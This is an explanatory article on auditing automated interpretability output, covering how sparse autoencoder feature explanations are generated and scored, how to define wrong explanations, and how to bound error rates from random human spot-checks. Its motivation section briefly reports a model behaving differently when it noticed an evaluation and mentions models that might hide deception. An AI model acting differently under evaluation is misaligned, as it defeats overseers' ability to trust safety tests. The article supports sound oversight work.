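# Statistical guarantees from human spot-checks of automated interpretability output

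## Machine-written explanations and why people can check only a few

Automated interpretability is the use of language models to write short explanations of the internal parts of another model. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside neural networks. The explanations are cheap to produce, and public collections now cover tens of millions of parts. People could not read that many carefully, so anyone relying on them has to judge the whole collection by checking a small portion. Factory inspectors face the same problem with batches of goods, as do auditors with invoices, and much of the statistics they use applies here.

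### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each containing many small units called neurons. For every token the model reads (a word or a piece of one), each neuron outputs a number called its activation. The obvious way to find out what a neuron does is to collect the passages on which it is most active and look for what they share, but often they share very little. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier research found most neurons to be "polysemantic", meaning that the same neuron activates in quite different contexts.

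A sparse autoencoder is one attempt to get around this. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns the activations at some point in the model into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original activations from the few that are not. Each entry in the long list is a feature, which corresponds to a direction in the model's activations and is active on only a few inputs. Paulo and colleagues released explanations for dictionaries of about 16,000 to 262,000 features, of which fewer than 60 are active at a time. In their tests, features got clearly better explanations than neurons.

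Each dictionary covers one location in one model. A model has dozens of layers, and researchers train dictionaries of several sizes for each, so the number of components to explain (neurons or features) soon reaches the millions.

### From activations to a scored explanation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the method for language models in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They showed GPT-4 passages on which a neuron was active, asked it for a short explanation, and then had GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from the explanation alone. The explanation's automated score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. They did this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. According to OpenAI's summary of the project, the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. A little over 1,000 neurons, roughly one in 300, had explanations that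 scored at least 0.8.

Paulo and colleagues built a cheaper pipeline for explaining features. They first passed 10 million tokens of text through the model and recorded where each feature was active. In one dictionary of 131,000 features, 15% were never active, or 5% when the passages were longer, and the pipeline can't explain such features. One feature in their paper was active on snippets such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back".

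Next, the pipeline gives an explainer model, Llama 3.1 70b Instruct, 40 such snippets of 32 tokens each, or 1,280 tokens in all. The prompt highlights the activating tokens and lists how strongly the feature responded to them. For this feature, the explainer described the activating words, in substance, as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or a reversal. Explanations tend to be too narrow when the snippets show only strong activations, and can be too vague when they cover the whole range.

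To score the explanation, a scorer model then uses it to sort other snippets into those on which the feature is active and those on which it is not. It should mark a snippet about needing to go back as active, but not one about a baritone. Paulo and colleagues call this test detection. In a variant called fuzzing, particular tokens in each snippet are highlighted, and the scorer judges whether the highlighting is right. Fuzzing therefore tests whether the explanation picks out the correct words as well as the correct kind of passage.

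The same paper compared these scores with human judgement. People rated 81 explanations against 700 contexts on a four-point scale, from "not related to the text" up to a description that fits the activating tokens. On a rank correlation, where 1 means identical ordering and 0 means no relation, fuzzing reached 0.69, the older prediction-based score 0.60 and detection 0.59. Two other scoring methods reached only 0.34 and 0.32. The first three are good enough to sort promising explanations from hopeless ones, but they do not show how many are wrong. Even a scorer that ranked explanations exactly as people do would not show where in the ranking they stop being right, so people still have to check explanations themselves.

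The collections are now a couple of hundred times larger than those in the early work. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) is a public suite of interpretability tools for the whole Gemma 3 family of models. In January 2026, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) announced in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that Neuronpedia, an open platform for exploring the insides of models, had browsable pages for more than 64 million Gemma Scope 2 features across ten models. That count includes features from transcoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders. This is probably the largest public set, although machine-written labels for some models were still being added at the time. For one feature in the 27-billion-parameter model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's full explanation is "at least 6 months", and the page shows "No Scores" where an automated score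 would appear.

### Why anyone wants every component explained

Researchers want complete coverage because behavioural tests may not show why a model behaves well. It may be aiming at what its developers intended, or it may have recognised the test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved differently when it picked up signs of an evaluation, making its safety results harder to interpret. OpenAI gave a similar reason in 2023, writing that a model's outputs might not reveal whether it engages in deception.

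If a model's behaviour cannot show what it is aiming at, its internals might. A safety team would most like to establish that no part of the model serves some other goal. One good explanation is enough to discover a suspicious feature, but ruling out such features takes a catalogue of explanations that is complete and mostly right. Barez and colleagues call the programme that pursues this "ambitious interpretability", and they report its proponents' argument that partial understanding cannot exclude hidden failure modes.

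Many researchers doubt that the programme is worth the effort. The rival camp in the same survey, "pragmatic interpretability", holds that useful safety work does not require full understanding. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the team has given fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, which suggests they lean the same way. But anyone who wants to draw conclusions from a full catalogue needs to know how much of it is wrong.

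### What writing costs and what checking costs

Suppose a laboratory has one explanation for each of a million features. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing them would cost about $200. Scoring costs more because the scorer has to read many snippets for each explanation. By their figures, scoring all million with Llama 70b, at 100 snippets each, would cost about $5,900 for detection and $6,800 for fuzzing. The older prediction-based score, run token by token on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would cost about $2.2 million, which is why they looked for alternatives.

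Human time is harder to estimate because few studies report it. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of features (which they call neurons) in image models and asked people to do the explainer's and the scorer's jobs. Each participant studied five images per neuron and described the common concept, then predicted how active the neuron would be on every patch of ten further images, 160 judgements in all. The researchers limited the survey to two neurons, one for tree branches and one for water, because those two took participants 25 minutes on average.

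That is 12.5 minutes per neuron. At this pace, reviewing a million explanations takes about 208,000 hours, and reviewing a 5% sample of 50,000 takes about 10,400 hours.

| Task, for 1,000,000 explanations | Who does it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write all of them | Llama 3.1 70b | about $200 |
| Score all of them by detection | Llama 70b | about $5,900 |
| Score all of them by fuzzing | Llama 70b | about $6,800 |
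| Review all of them | people, 12.5 minutes each | about 208,000 hours |
| Review a random 5% | people, 12.5 minutes each | about 10,400 hours |

At 1,800 working hours a year, one person would need about 116 years to do the full review and nearly six to do the 5% sample. Even at $20 an hour, the 5% sample would cost about $208,000, a thousand times the price of writing all one million explanations.

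The hours are only a rough guide. Reading a finished explanation and passing or failing it is less work than those participants had to do. But branches and water are easy concepts, and Chiaburu and colleagues still had to exclude 5 of their 21 participants because their descriptions were missing or too vague to use. A feature in a large language model can be much more obscure. The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact pace, since a million explanations would still take about 33,000 hours at two minutes per review.

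Barez and colleagues accept that people will see only a fraction of the explanations. They worry that one explainer model can make the same systematic error on every feature it analyses, and that polished output invites too much trust. The first of their five safeguards is therefore to have auditors draw a random share of the explanations, "e.g., 5%", for experts to review. The sample should span different feature types and levels of difficulty. The experts should not know which items were drawn at random, which ones an automated check had flagged and which ones another method had already verified. Otherwise, a reviewer will look for faults in a flagged item and may approve a verified one without checking it carefully.

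Another proposed safeguard is for pipelines to report estimated error rates alongside their findings. The survey gives no statistical argument for reviewing 5% and does not specify what error rate an auditor could claim after doing so.

### What a random sample can support

The population is the full set being studied, here the 1,000,000 explanations. An explanation is wrong if it fails a written pass/fail test that the auditors fixed before the review began (deciding what the test should contain is a hard problem in itself). The error rate is the share of the population that is wrong, so if 30,000 explanations fail, the error rate is 3%. The auditors don't know this rate and could measure it directly only by checking every explanation, which would take 208,000 hours.

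A random sample is a set of explanations chosen by chance alone. The auditors number the explanations from 1 to 1,000,000 and have a computer draw, say, 500 different numbers so that every possible set of 500 is equally likely. People review only those 500 explanations.

If they find no errors in 500 random draws, the error rate may still be above zero, since the sample could easily miss a few thousand bad explanations in a million. But a high error rate becomes hard to believe. For example, if half of the million were wrong, ten random draws would all be correct only about once in 1,000 attempts, because the chance halves with each draw. Ten correct explanations in a row are therefore strong evidence that the error rate is below one half. The upper bound puts a number on this reasoning. It is the highest error rate still compatible with the sample, and an auditor would report it in a form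 such as "at most so many percent of these explanations are wrong".

Each such statement comes with a confidence level, often 95%, which describes how reliable the procedure is. If auditors repeatedly drew fresh samples from the same million and computed a bound from each, the actual error rate would be no higher than the bound in at least 95% of cases. The rest of the bounds would be too low because of bad luck in the draw, and an auditor with only one sample cannot tell whether its bound is one of them. A 95% confidence level also does not mean there is a 95% chance that this particular million has an error rate under the bound. Calculating that chance would require an assumption, made before the review, about which error rates were likely.

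The guarantee depends only on the random draw. It needs no assumption about how the errors arise, which helps in automated interpretability because nobody has a trustworthy model of how a language model goes wrong when it explains features. The errors need not be independent. All 30,000 wrong explanations might concern features in a single layer, or they might stem from one flaw in the explainer, the kind of shared error that Barez and colleagues fear. Each explanation drawn from the full list would still have a 3% chance of being wrong, because every explanation is equally likely to be drawn.

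The guarantee depends on drawing the sample at random. The first 500 explanations on the list may all come from one layer of one model. A reviewer who picks the 500 with the best automated scores, or who browses for interesting features, learns only about explanations of that kind. Any of these samples might happen to give the right error rate for the million, but to defend the figure, the reviewer would have to argue that the explanations they skipped resemble the ones they read.

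## Deciding what is sampled and what counts as a wrong explanation

Suppose an auditor reports, with 95% confidence, that at most 1% of a laboratory's explanations are wrong. To use that figure, a reader needs to know what made an explanation wrong (the pass/fail test), what counted as one explanation (the unit), and which list the auditor drew from (the sampling frame). Auditors have to write down all three before the review begins, because each can change the error rate by more than sampling error is likely to.

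The choice of test alone can change the share of explanations counted as wrong almost tenfold. Parkhamchuk and Payne, working in the autumn 2025 cohort of the SPAR research programme, checked the explanations of 50 features in a small Gemma 2 model. They had generated the explanations with Delphi, the open-source pipeline that Paulo and colleagues released. To pass, an explanation had to cover most of the feature's activations, hold up on edge cases, have clear boundaries, mention any clear effect on the model's output and stay within two brief sentences. Nineteen of the 50 explanations (38%) failed.

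Only two of the 19 explanations were factually wrong. One of these mentioned "short substrings" for a feature that is active on tokens ending in "u". Seven more had the wrong scope, seven described inputs although the feature seemed to be about output, and three were accurate but hard to read. An auditor who counts only factual errors would report an error rate of 4% for the 50 explanations. Including the scope errors raises the rate to 18%, and including the explanations that missed the output raises it to 32%. Reviewers who could define "wrong" after the review could therefore choose which of these rates to report.

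### Testing an explanation against its component

A high automated score doesn't guarantee that an explanation is good. Counting every explanation below some score as wrong would be the easiest test, but it wouldn't require a sample, because a program could count those failures across the full million explanations.

An early demonstration came from *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), which studied the explanations that Bills and colleagues had generated with GPT-4. A neuron might be active only on "2000" but have the explanation "years 2000 and 2001", so that half of what the explanation predicts is false. The explanation's score is based on ten passages, five from the neuron's strongest activations and five random, so the mistake shows up only if a random passage mentions 2001. If one passage in a thousand does, the chance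 of catching the mistake is about 0.5%, and the explanation could otherwise get a perfect score.

Even a scorer that ignored the explanation could do well on some of these tests. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored runs of fuzzing, the test with highlighted tokens, for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. In 91% of the active snippets, the strongest activation fell on the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is highlighted reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and inactive snippets) of 0.979, while the language models that read the explanations reached 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens were highlighted, and under another assumption about them the rule scored 0.880. In the few snippets where the rule gives the wrong answer, the language models showed no sign of using it. Their scores may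 therefore still carry information, but a score above 0.8 is weak evidence on its own that an explanation is correct, because a rule that never reads the explanation can also reach it.

A better test measures two kinds of error separately. An explanation's precision is the share of the inputs it describes that activate the component. Its recall is the share of activating inputs that it describes. For the neuron that is active only on "2000", the explanation has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

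Huang and colleagues measured both precision and recall for 300 explanations, chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 that, by their count, scored at least 0.8. For precision, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing what the explanation describes, then checked whether the neuron was active. For recall, they searched a large corpus for tokens that activate the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fits the explanation. Mean precision was 0.64 and mean recall was 0.50, although these explanations were in the top 0.6% of the collection by GPT-4's own scoring. For example, a neuron explained as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

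Explanations of features tend to be too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes current pipelines as systematically high in recall and low in precision. If a feature is active on "Tom" only after "Hello", and the sampled text has no "Tom" without "Hello" before it, the explanation will probably leave out the condition. It will still get a perfect score, because the scoring text also lacks such cases. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples from Neuronpedia. One explanation was about web development instructions, but texts written to match it produced no activation, and the feature turned out to respond to the programming language Dart. The other was "third-person singular verbs", for a feature that actually responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

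Researchers often combine precision and recall into their harmonic mean, the F1 score, but a pass/fail test should set a separate minimum for each. An explanation with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.39 has the same F1 score, 0.56, as one with a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 1. A safety team that wants to rule out hidden purposes needs high recall, since low recall means the feature is active in situations that the explanation doesn't mention. A team that wants to use a "harmful requests" feature as an alarm should worry more about precision, since at a precision of 0.5 the feature misses half of all harmful requests.

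An explanation can have low precision because of the feature rather than the explainer. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested features without using explanations. They showed GPT-4.1-mini passages that activate a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with automated scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Human judges rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for actual examples. Some features activate on only some of the texts that fit their pattern, so no short description of them would be precise. Auditors have to decide whether to fail such explanations. It seems right to fail them if anyone is going to rely on them,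 because they predict activity that doesn't occur.

### When the test is about effects

Precision and recall concern when a component is active. In a causal test, the experimenter changes the component and observes what the model then does. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The experimenter reruns the prompt but overwrites one neuron's activation with its value from "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001.

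In tests of this kind on tasks such as verb tense and capital cities, the neurons selected by GPT-4's explanations changed the output about as much as randomly chosen neurons did on most tasks, with numbers the one exception. Changing a single neuron was not enough on any task tested. This makes a causal test harder to use in an audit, since an accurate explanation might fail it merely because one component has too little influence.

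Paulo and colleagues devised a causal test for features in which they strengthen a feature while the model generates text. A scorer model then estimates how much more plausible this text makes the explanation, compared with text generated without the change. On average, features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than features with high scores.

Auditors could reach opposite verdicts on an explanation of the "reputation" feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9b, depending on whether they test it against inputs or effects. Strengthening the feature makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but the feature has no simple description in terms of inputs. Its detection score is 0.6, where guessing would give about 0.5. An auditor who fails everything below 0.7 would count its explanation as wrong, while one who tests effects would accept "makes the model write about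 reputation" as correct. The feature is active where the next word is likely to concern reputation, but to recognise those passages, a scorer has to guess what the model is about to write.

The reverse happens with feature 11 in the sample that Parkhamchuk and Payne examined. Delphi's explanation describes input patterns and scores 85.5% on detection, while a human expert's explanation, that the feature predicts a next word related to applications, scores 55%. With a threshold of 0.7, the first would pass and the second would fail. Over 27 features, the experts' explanations averaged 58% on detection and Delphi's averaged 85%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the scorer penalises careful qualifications. That may be right, but Paulo and colleagues found that human explanations scored about as well as machine ones, so the gap here may come from asking the experts to include edge cases and output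 effects.

An auditor should probably test each explanation for what it claims, using limits on precision and recall for claims about inputs and a causal test for claims about output. An audit of inputs alone can also be useful if the auditor reports its bound as a bound on errors about inputs. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are output features, which would be about 150,000 in a million if that share held elsewhere.

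### Putting the test in writing

Explanations are often too vague to check as they stand. Huang and colleagues found "related to" in more than 30% of the 2023 explanations. One of their examples is "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might or might not include pasta. Another is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", where reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether a question mark counts. The written test has to specify how reviewers should read such phrases. The simplest rule is to interpret an explanation as including everything its words cover, which gives vague explanations low precision.

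A test might then pass an explanation about inputs if the feature is active on at least 16 of 20 new passages that match the explanation, and at least 16 of 20 passages that activate the feature match the explanation. The 16 is only an illustration, and a laboratory with more at stake would set it higher. The choice of passages matters at least as much. According to Parkhamchuk and Payne, more than 98% of a feature's activations are in the weaker range, where patterns look much noisier than in the strongest examples. If the 20 activating passages are all strong ones, the test will miss most of what the feature does.

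Inactive passages cause a similar problem. Paulo and colleagues point out that most features are active on less than 0.1% of the text, so a random inactive passage will rarely contain even the relevant word. Such a passage can't show whether the feature responds to the word everywhere or only in one context. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore adds harder examples, in which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. An auditor could require a few of these for every explanation.

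Twenty passages are also a small sample. A feature whose true precision is exactly 0.8 would reach 16 out of 20 only about 63% of the time, so a borderline explanation could pass with one set of passages and fail with another. Auditors can deal with this by having a computer select the passages under a fixed rule before anyone reviews them. Each explanation in the population is then either right or wrong before any are drawn for the audit, which is an assumption behind the error rate. Reviewers may still misapply the test, which requires a separate correction.

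### What counts as one explanation

The obvious unit to sample, one feature with its explanation, is too small to reveal some errors. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a visual tool for diagnosing explanations, which three interpretability experts used on a Gemma 2 9b dictionary of 16,384 features. One expert compared two features whose explanations had looked faithful on their own. Feature 13256 was active on "state", while feature 13143 was active on words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and seemed to cover every word beginning with "sta" except "state". The expert judged that the dictionary had split one pattern at an arbitrary place. A reviewer who saw only one of the features would have had no reason to fail its explanation.

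Random draws of single features will almost never bring such a pair together. In a sample of 500 from a million, the chance of getting both members of a particular pair is about one in four million. Sampling pairs instead doesn't help much, because a million features form about 500 billion pairs, nearly all of them unrelated. Kim and colleagues narrowed the search by comparing only features with similar directions. Auditors could do something similar while still sampling single features. They would draw features at random, show the reviewer each one's closest neighbours too, and fail the explanation if it doesn't hold up beside them.

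The same arrangement helps with explanations that are accurate but also fit other features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed labels that researchers wrote by hand for 722 features of two small models. There were only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" appeared on 101 features in 18 layers. Ordinary detection scores can't reveal this overlap, because "plural nouns" may predict each of the 101 features quite well. McCann proposes a discrimination test, in which a judge model uses the explanation to tell texts that activate the feature from texts that activate a similar one. An explanation that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5.

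Some of this sharing is harmless, because a user who also knows the layer can tell many of those 101 features apart, and some labels came with notes, such as "algebra contexts", that the count ignores. But ten features labelled "she" all came from one location in one model. Those ten explanations count as wrong if the catalogue is supposed to identify features, but not necessarily if it is only supposed to describe them.

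McCann's figures also show how much the unit matters when explanations repeat. If the explanation "plural nouns" were wrong wherever it appears, the error rate would be 0.4% counted by distinct explanation (1 of 235) and 14% counted by feature (101 of 722). The feature is usually the better unit, since people look up features. An auditor who removes duplicate explanations to save reviewing time changes the unit from features to distinct explanations, perhaps without noticing.

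### Which features are on the list

The sampling frame is the list the computer draws from. An explanation that isn't on the list can't enter the sample, so the bound doesn't cover it.

In the large dictionary that Paulo and colleagues explained, 15% of features were never active and another 15% were active no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens. If a laboratory starts from a million features with the same shares, 150,000 have no explanations because they were never active. Another 150,000 have explanations based on at most 200 activations, or one in every 50,000 tokens. The laboratory might want to drop this second group too, and Paulo and colleagues left features with fewer than 200 activations out of their causal tests.

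If the auditors drop both groups, the frame has 700,000 explanations. Say the review gives an upper bound of 1%, so that at most 7,000 of them are wrong. The review provides no evidence about the other 300,000 features, whose explanations might all be wrong or missing. The most that the auditors can say about the million is that no more than 307,000 features, or 30.7%, lack a correct explanation. In general, if U is the bound for the frame and d is the share of features left out, the bound for the full set is

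(1 − d) × U + d.

If d is 0.3, this can't fall below 30%, however many explanations people review. The auditors could still report 1% if they state that it applies only to features active more than 200 times in that text.

Filters can remove much more than this. Tian and colleagues drew 10,000 features at random from a dictionary of a million, then kept the 2,061 that had at least 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens and for which 90% of the passages still worked after shortening. They note that this filtering may favour simpler features, so the precision problem they found in high-scoring features could be worse in the four-fifths they excluded. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* likewise draws its 100 random features only from active ones. Both choices make sense for those experiments, but an audit that copied them would cover a much smaller population than readers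 would assume from its headline.

Which features are on the list also depends on the text used. When Paulo and colleagues switched to the Pile, a collection closer to the dictionary's training data, only 1% of features were never active, and the share with fewer than 200 activations fell from 30% to 15%. A feature that is inactive on web pages may also be active on what users type, so the definition of the frame has to specify the text, the number of tokens and the passage length.

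Even a list of every feature would omit part of a model's activations, because a sparse autoencoder reconstructs them only approximately and the remainder belongs to no feature. Paulo and colleagues had to add this remainder back separately when they switched features off. It has no explanation to sample, so a bound on the explanations does not cover whatever the model does with the remainder, which limits any claim about the model as a whole.

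### How often explanations are wrong at present

None of the published studies gives an error rate that an auditor could adopt unchanged. They test different things and choose features differently, and several report averages when an auditor needs a count of failures.

| Study | Explanations or features | Selection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 300 neuron explanations | random, from those scoring at least 0.8 | mean precision 0.64, mean recall 0.50 |
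| Tian and colleagues | 1,347 features scoring at least 0.9 | random, then heavily filtered | 6.1% active on half or fewer of similar texts |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne | 50 feature explanations | the first 50 in the dictionary | 38% fail one of five criteria, 4% factually wrong |
| *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* | a subset of its features | informal | about half fall short of near-perfect |
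| Kim and colleagues | 16,384 features | all, mostly labelled by a classifier | 49% to 55% not well explained |

The 2023 figures are now mainly of historical interest, since they concern neurons and an early explainer. They also can't be turned into an error rate, because a mean precision of 0.64 could come from explanations that are all mediocre or from a mixture of perfect and useless ones.

Parkhamchuk and Payne come closest to an audit. They used written criteria and gave a verdict on every explanation, but they took the first 50 features instead of a random sample. The order of features in a dictionary probably means little, so the first 50 may well be typical.

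Kim and colleagues report the largest figures, which also need the most caution. Each expert gave a final category by hand to only about 100 features, which the software had selected for being informative rather than at random. A classifier then labelled the rest. Its labels scored between 0.23 and 0.29, where 1 would be perfect, against a reference set that one of the researchers prepared. In the experts' totals, about 45% of all features had no coherent pattern, so no explanation could have been right, while only 5% to 9% had a pattern that the explanations missed. The error rate is therefore about half if an explanation of a patternless feature counts as wrong, and below 10% if it does not.

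Despite their flaws, the studies agree that the rate of wrong explanations is currently in the range of per cent rather than a few per million. Even the 4% rate of plain factual errors would mean 40,000 wrong explanations in a million, and a random sample of 500 would contain about 20 of them. At 38%, it would contain about 190. At such rates, a few hundred reviews are enough to show that a collection has a serious problem. If reviewers find no wrong explanations in a sample from a similar collection, readers should suspect the test or the sampling frame before crediting the explainer.

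Some narrower errors are much rarer. By the three experts' totals, 18 to 57 of the 16,384 features belong to arbitrarily split pairs like the "sta" one (roughly 1,100 to 3,500 per million). Reviewers checking a sample of 500 would find one or two at best, even if they looked at the neighbours. None of these studies measured how often a feature with a dangerous function gets a harmless explanation. If that happens only a few times in a million, a sample of 500 will almost certainly contain no cases.

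## Bounding the error rate from a simple random sample

Once the auditors have fixed the test and the sampling frame, the upper bound on the error rate depends on how many explanations reviewers checked and how many of those were wrong. The calculations below assume that reviewers apply the test without mistakes.

### Clean samples

The simplest case is a clean sample, in which every explanation passes. If a share p of the explanations is wrong, a random draw brings up a correct one with probability 1 − p, and n draws all bring up correct ones with probability

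(1 − p)^n.

If the error rate is 1%, 100 randomly sampled reviews will all pass about 37% of the time, so 100 clean reviews are weak evidence that the rate is below 1%. With 299 reviews, the chance drops to just under 5%. If all 299 pass, either the error rate is below 1% or the auditors got a result that had less than a 5% chance of occurring, which is why 1% is a 95% upper bound on the error rate.

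To plan a review, auditors choose the risk they will accept of reporting a bound that is too low. This risk, α, is one minus the confidence level. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to α and solving for n gives

n = ln α / ln(1 − p).

With α = 0.05 and p = 0.01, this is −2.9957 / −0.01005 = 298.07, which rounds up to 299. The same calculation gives the number of clean reviews for other bounds:

| Upper bound on the error rate | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
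|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 135 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |

Raising the confidence level takes fewer extra reviews than tightening the bound. Moving from 95% to 99.9% confidence makes the risk of a wrong bound 50 times smaller but takes only 2.3 times as many reviews, because n grows logarithmically as the risk shrinks. A bound ten times tighter takes ten times as many reviews, because n is inversely proportional to the bound. At the earlier pace of 12.5 minutes per review, a 1% bound takes about 62 hours of reviewing at 95% confidence and 143 hours at 99.9%. At 95% confidence, a 0.1% bound takes 624 hours and a 0.01% bound takes 6,241, or about three and a half working years for one person.

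Auditors who already have a clean sample can turn the formula round and get the bound from n:

U = 1 − α^(1/n).

At 95% confidence, the bound after n clean reviews is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. After 500 clean reviews, the bound is about 0.6% (0.597% without the approximation), or up to 6,000 wrong explanations in the million. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and at 99.9% it becomes 6.9.

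Statisticians call this the rule of three and usually cite a medical paper for it, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983). *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) repeats one of that paper's examples. The standard contrast agent in radiology causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in its first 167. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, on the new agent's reaction rate, so the new agent could still be twelve times as risky as the standard one.

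In the 1990s, some surgeons claimed series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. Such a record does not show that the risk is zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended that surgeons use the rule of three for series of more than 30 patients. The rule somewhat overstates the bound in smaller samples. After 10 reviews with no errors, it gives 30%, while the exact formula gives 26%.

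### Samples that contain errors

Even a good collection of explanations can fail to produce an error-free sample. If only 0.1% of the explanations were wrong, a tenth of the 1% bound, a random sample of 299 would still contain at least one error about 26% of the time. At the 4% rate of plain factual errors that Parkhamchuk and Payne found, only about one in 200,000 such samples would be error-free.

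The Clopper-Pearson bound covers samples with any number of errors. If reviewers find k wrong explanations among n, the upper bound U is the error rate at which a sample would contain k errors or fewer only 5% of the time. For a single error, U solves

(1 − U)^n + n × U × (1 − U)^(n−1) = 0.05.

The left side adds the chance of no errors to the chance of exactly one. With 500 reviews and one error, U is about 0.95%. Larger values of k add more terms of the same kind, and a spreadsheet can solve for U with BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k). With k = 0, only (1 − U)^n remains, which gives the clean-sample formula. According to *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009), the rule of three comes from this bound, and no other popular frequentist method leads to it.

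An auditor who wants a 1% bound at 95% confidence needs 299 reviews if they contain no errors, 473 if they contain one, 628 if they contain two and 773 if they contain three. The first error therefore adds 174 reviews and the third adds 145. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three for losing its simplicity once the data contain events. That's fair, although there are similar approximations for one error (4.7/n), two (6.3/n) and three (7.8/n).

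Many introductory courses teach a different interval, based on the normal distribution, and auditors shouldn't use it here. It takes the observed share of errors, q, and adds a multiple of its estimated standard error:

q + 1.645 × √(q(1 − q)/n).

If reviewers find no errors in the sample, q is zero, so the second term is also zero and the formula gives an upper bound of zero, whether they reviewed ten items or ten thousand. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals when the number of observed events* (1997) makes this point about clinical studies, where the common approximate methods don't work if no patient has an adverse event.

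The normal formula is still unreliable when auditors find only a few errors. For one error in 30 reviews, it gives an upper bound of 8.7%, while the exact bound is 14.9%. Suppose the true error rate is 1% and auditors draw 300 explanations. The normal formula gives a bound below 1% if they find no errors (a 4.9% chance) or exactly one (a 14.9% chance), so its "95%" bound would be too low in about 20% of audits. The Clopper-Pearson bound would be too low only in the 4.9% of audits with no errors. Because errors come in whole numbers, its failure rate usually cannot be exactly 5%, so the method keeps the rate at or below 5%.

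### Why the number reviewed matters more than the share

None of these formulas depends on the population size. If 1% of the explanations in a collection are wrong, a random draw has a 1% chance of being wrong whether the collection holds ten thousand explanations or a billion, so 299 draws with no errors are about equally unlikely in both cases.

The formula (1 − p)^n is slightly inexact for small populations because auditors draw without replacement. Each correct explanation they remove raises the share of errors among those that remain, so a clean sample is slightly less likely than the formula implies. The bound is therefore slightly too high, which is the safe direction. With exact probabilities, the 299 reviews needed for a 1% bound fall to 298 in a population of 100,000, 294 in one of 10,000, and 258 in one of 1,000, where the sample is about a quarter of the population.

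Reviewing a fixed share of explanations, such as the 5% that Barez and colleagues suggest, gives a much tighter bound on the error rate in a large collection than in a small one. If 50 explanations from a collection of 1,000 are reviewed and all pass, as many as 56 of the 1,000 could still be wrong, an error rate of 5.6%. In a collection of a million, the same rule requires 50,000 reviews. If all of them pass, the upper bound is 58 wrong explanations, or 0.0058%.

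The two rates differ by a factor of nearly a thousand, but the counts, 56 and 58, are almost the same because each wrong explanation has a 5% chance of landing in a 5% sample, whatever the size of the collection. The collection must contain nearly 60 wrong explanations before the sample is 95% likely to include at least one. Reviewing a fixed share of the collection therefore limits how many wrong explanations can remain, while the limit on their rate depends on the number of explanations reviewed.

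Since auditors usually report a rate, they should choose a fixed number of explanations to review, not a percentage of the collection. For a 1% bound, the 5% rule reviews too few explanations in the small collection and about 167 times as many as needed in the large one. The extra reviews would be useful if the million explanations were almost free of errors and someone needed to show it. At present, they would mostly refine an error rate that a smaller sample had already revealed. If 4% of the million were wrong, 500 reviews would estimate the rate to within about 1.7 percentage points, and 50,000 would estimate it to within about 0.17 points. The additional precision would take over 10,000 hours of reviewing.

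### Reading published samples

People who check features by hand for research papers often look at only a few dozen. If all 30 features in a random sample passed, then at 95% confidence up to 9.5% of the population could still fail, or 95,000 in a million. If all 40 in a sample of 40 passed, the limit would be 7.2%.

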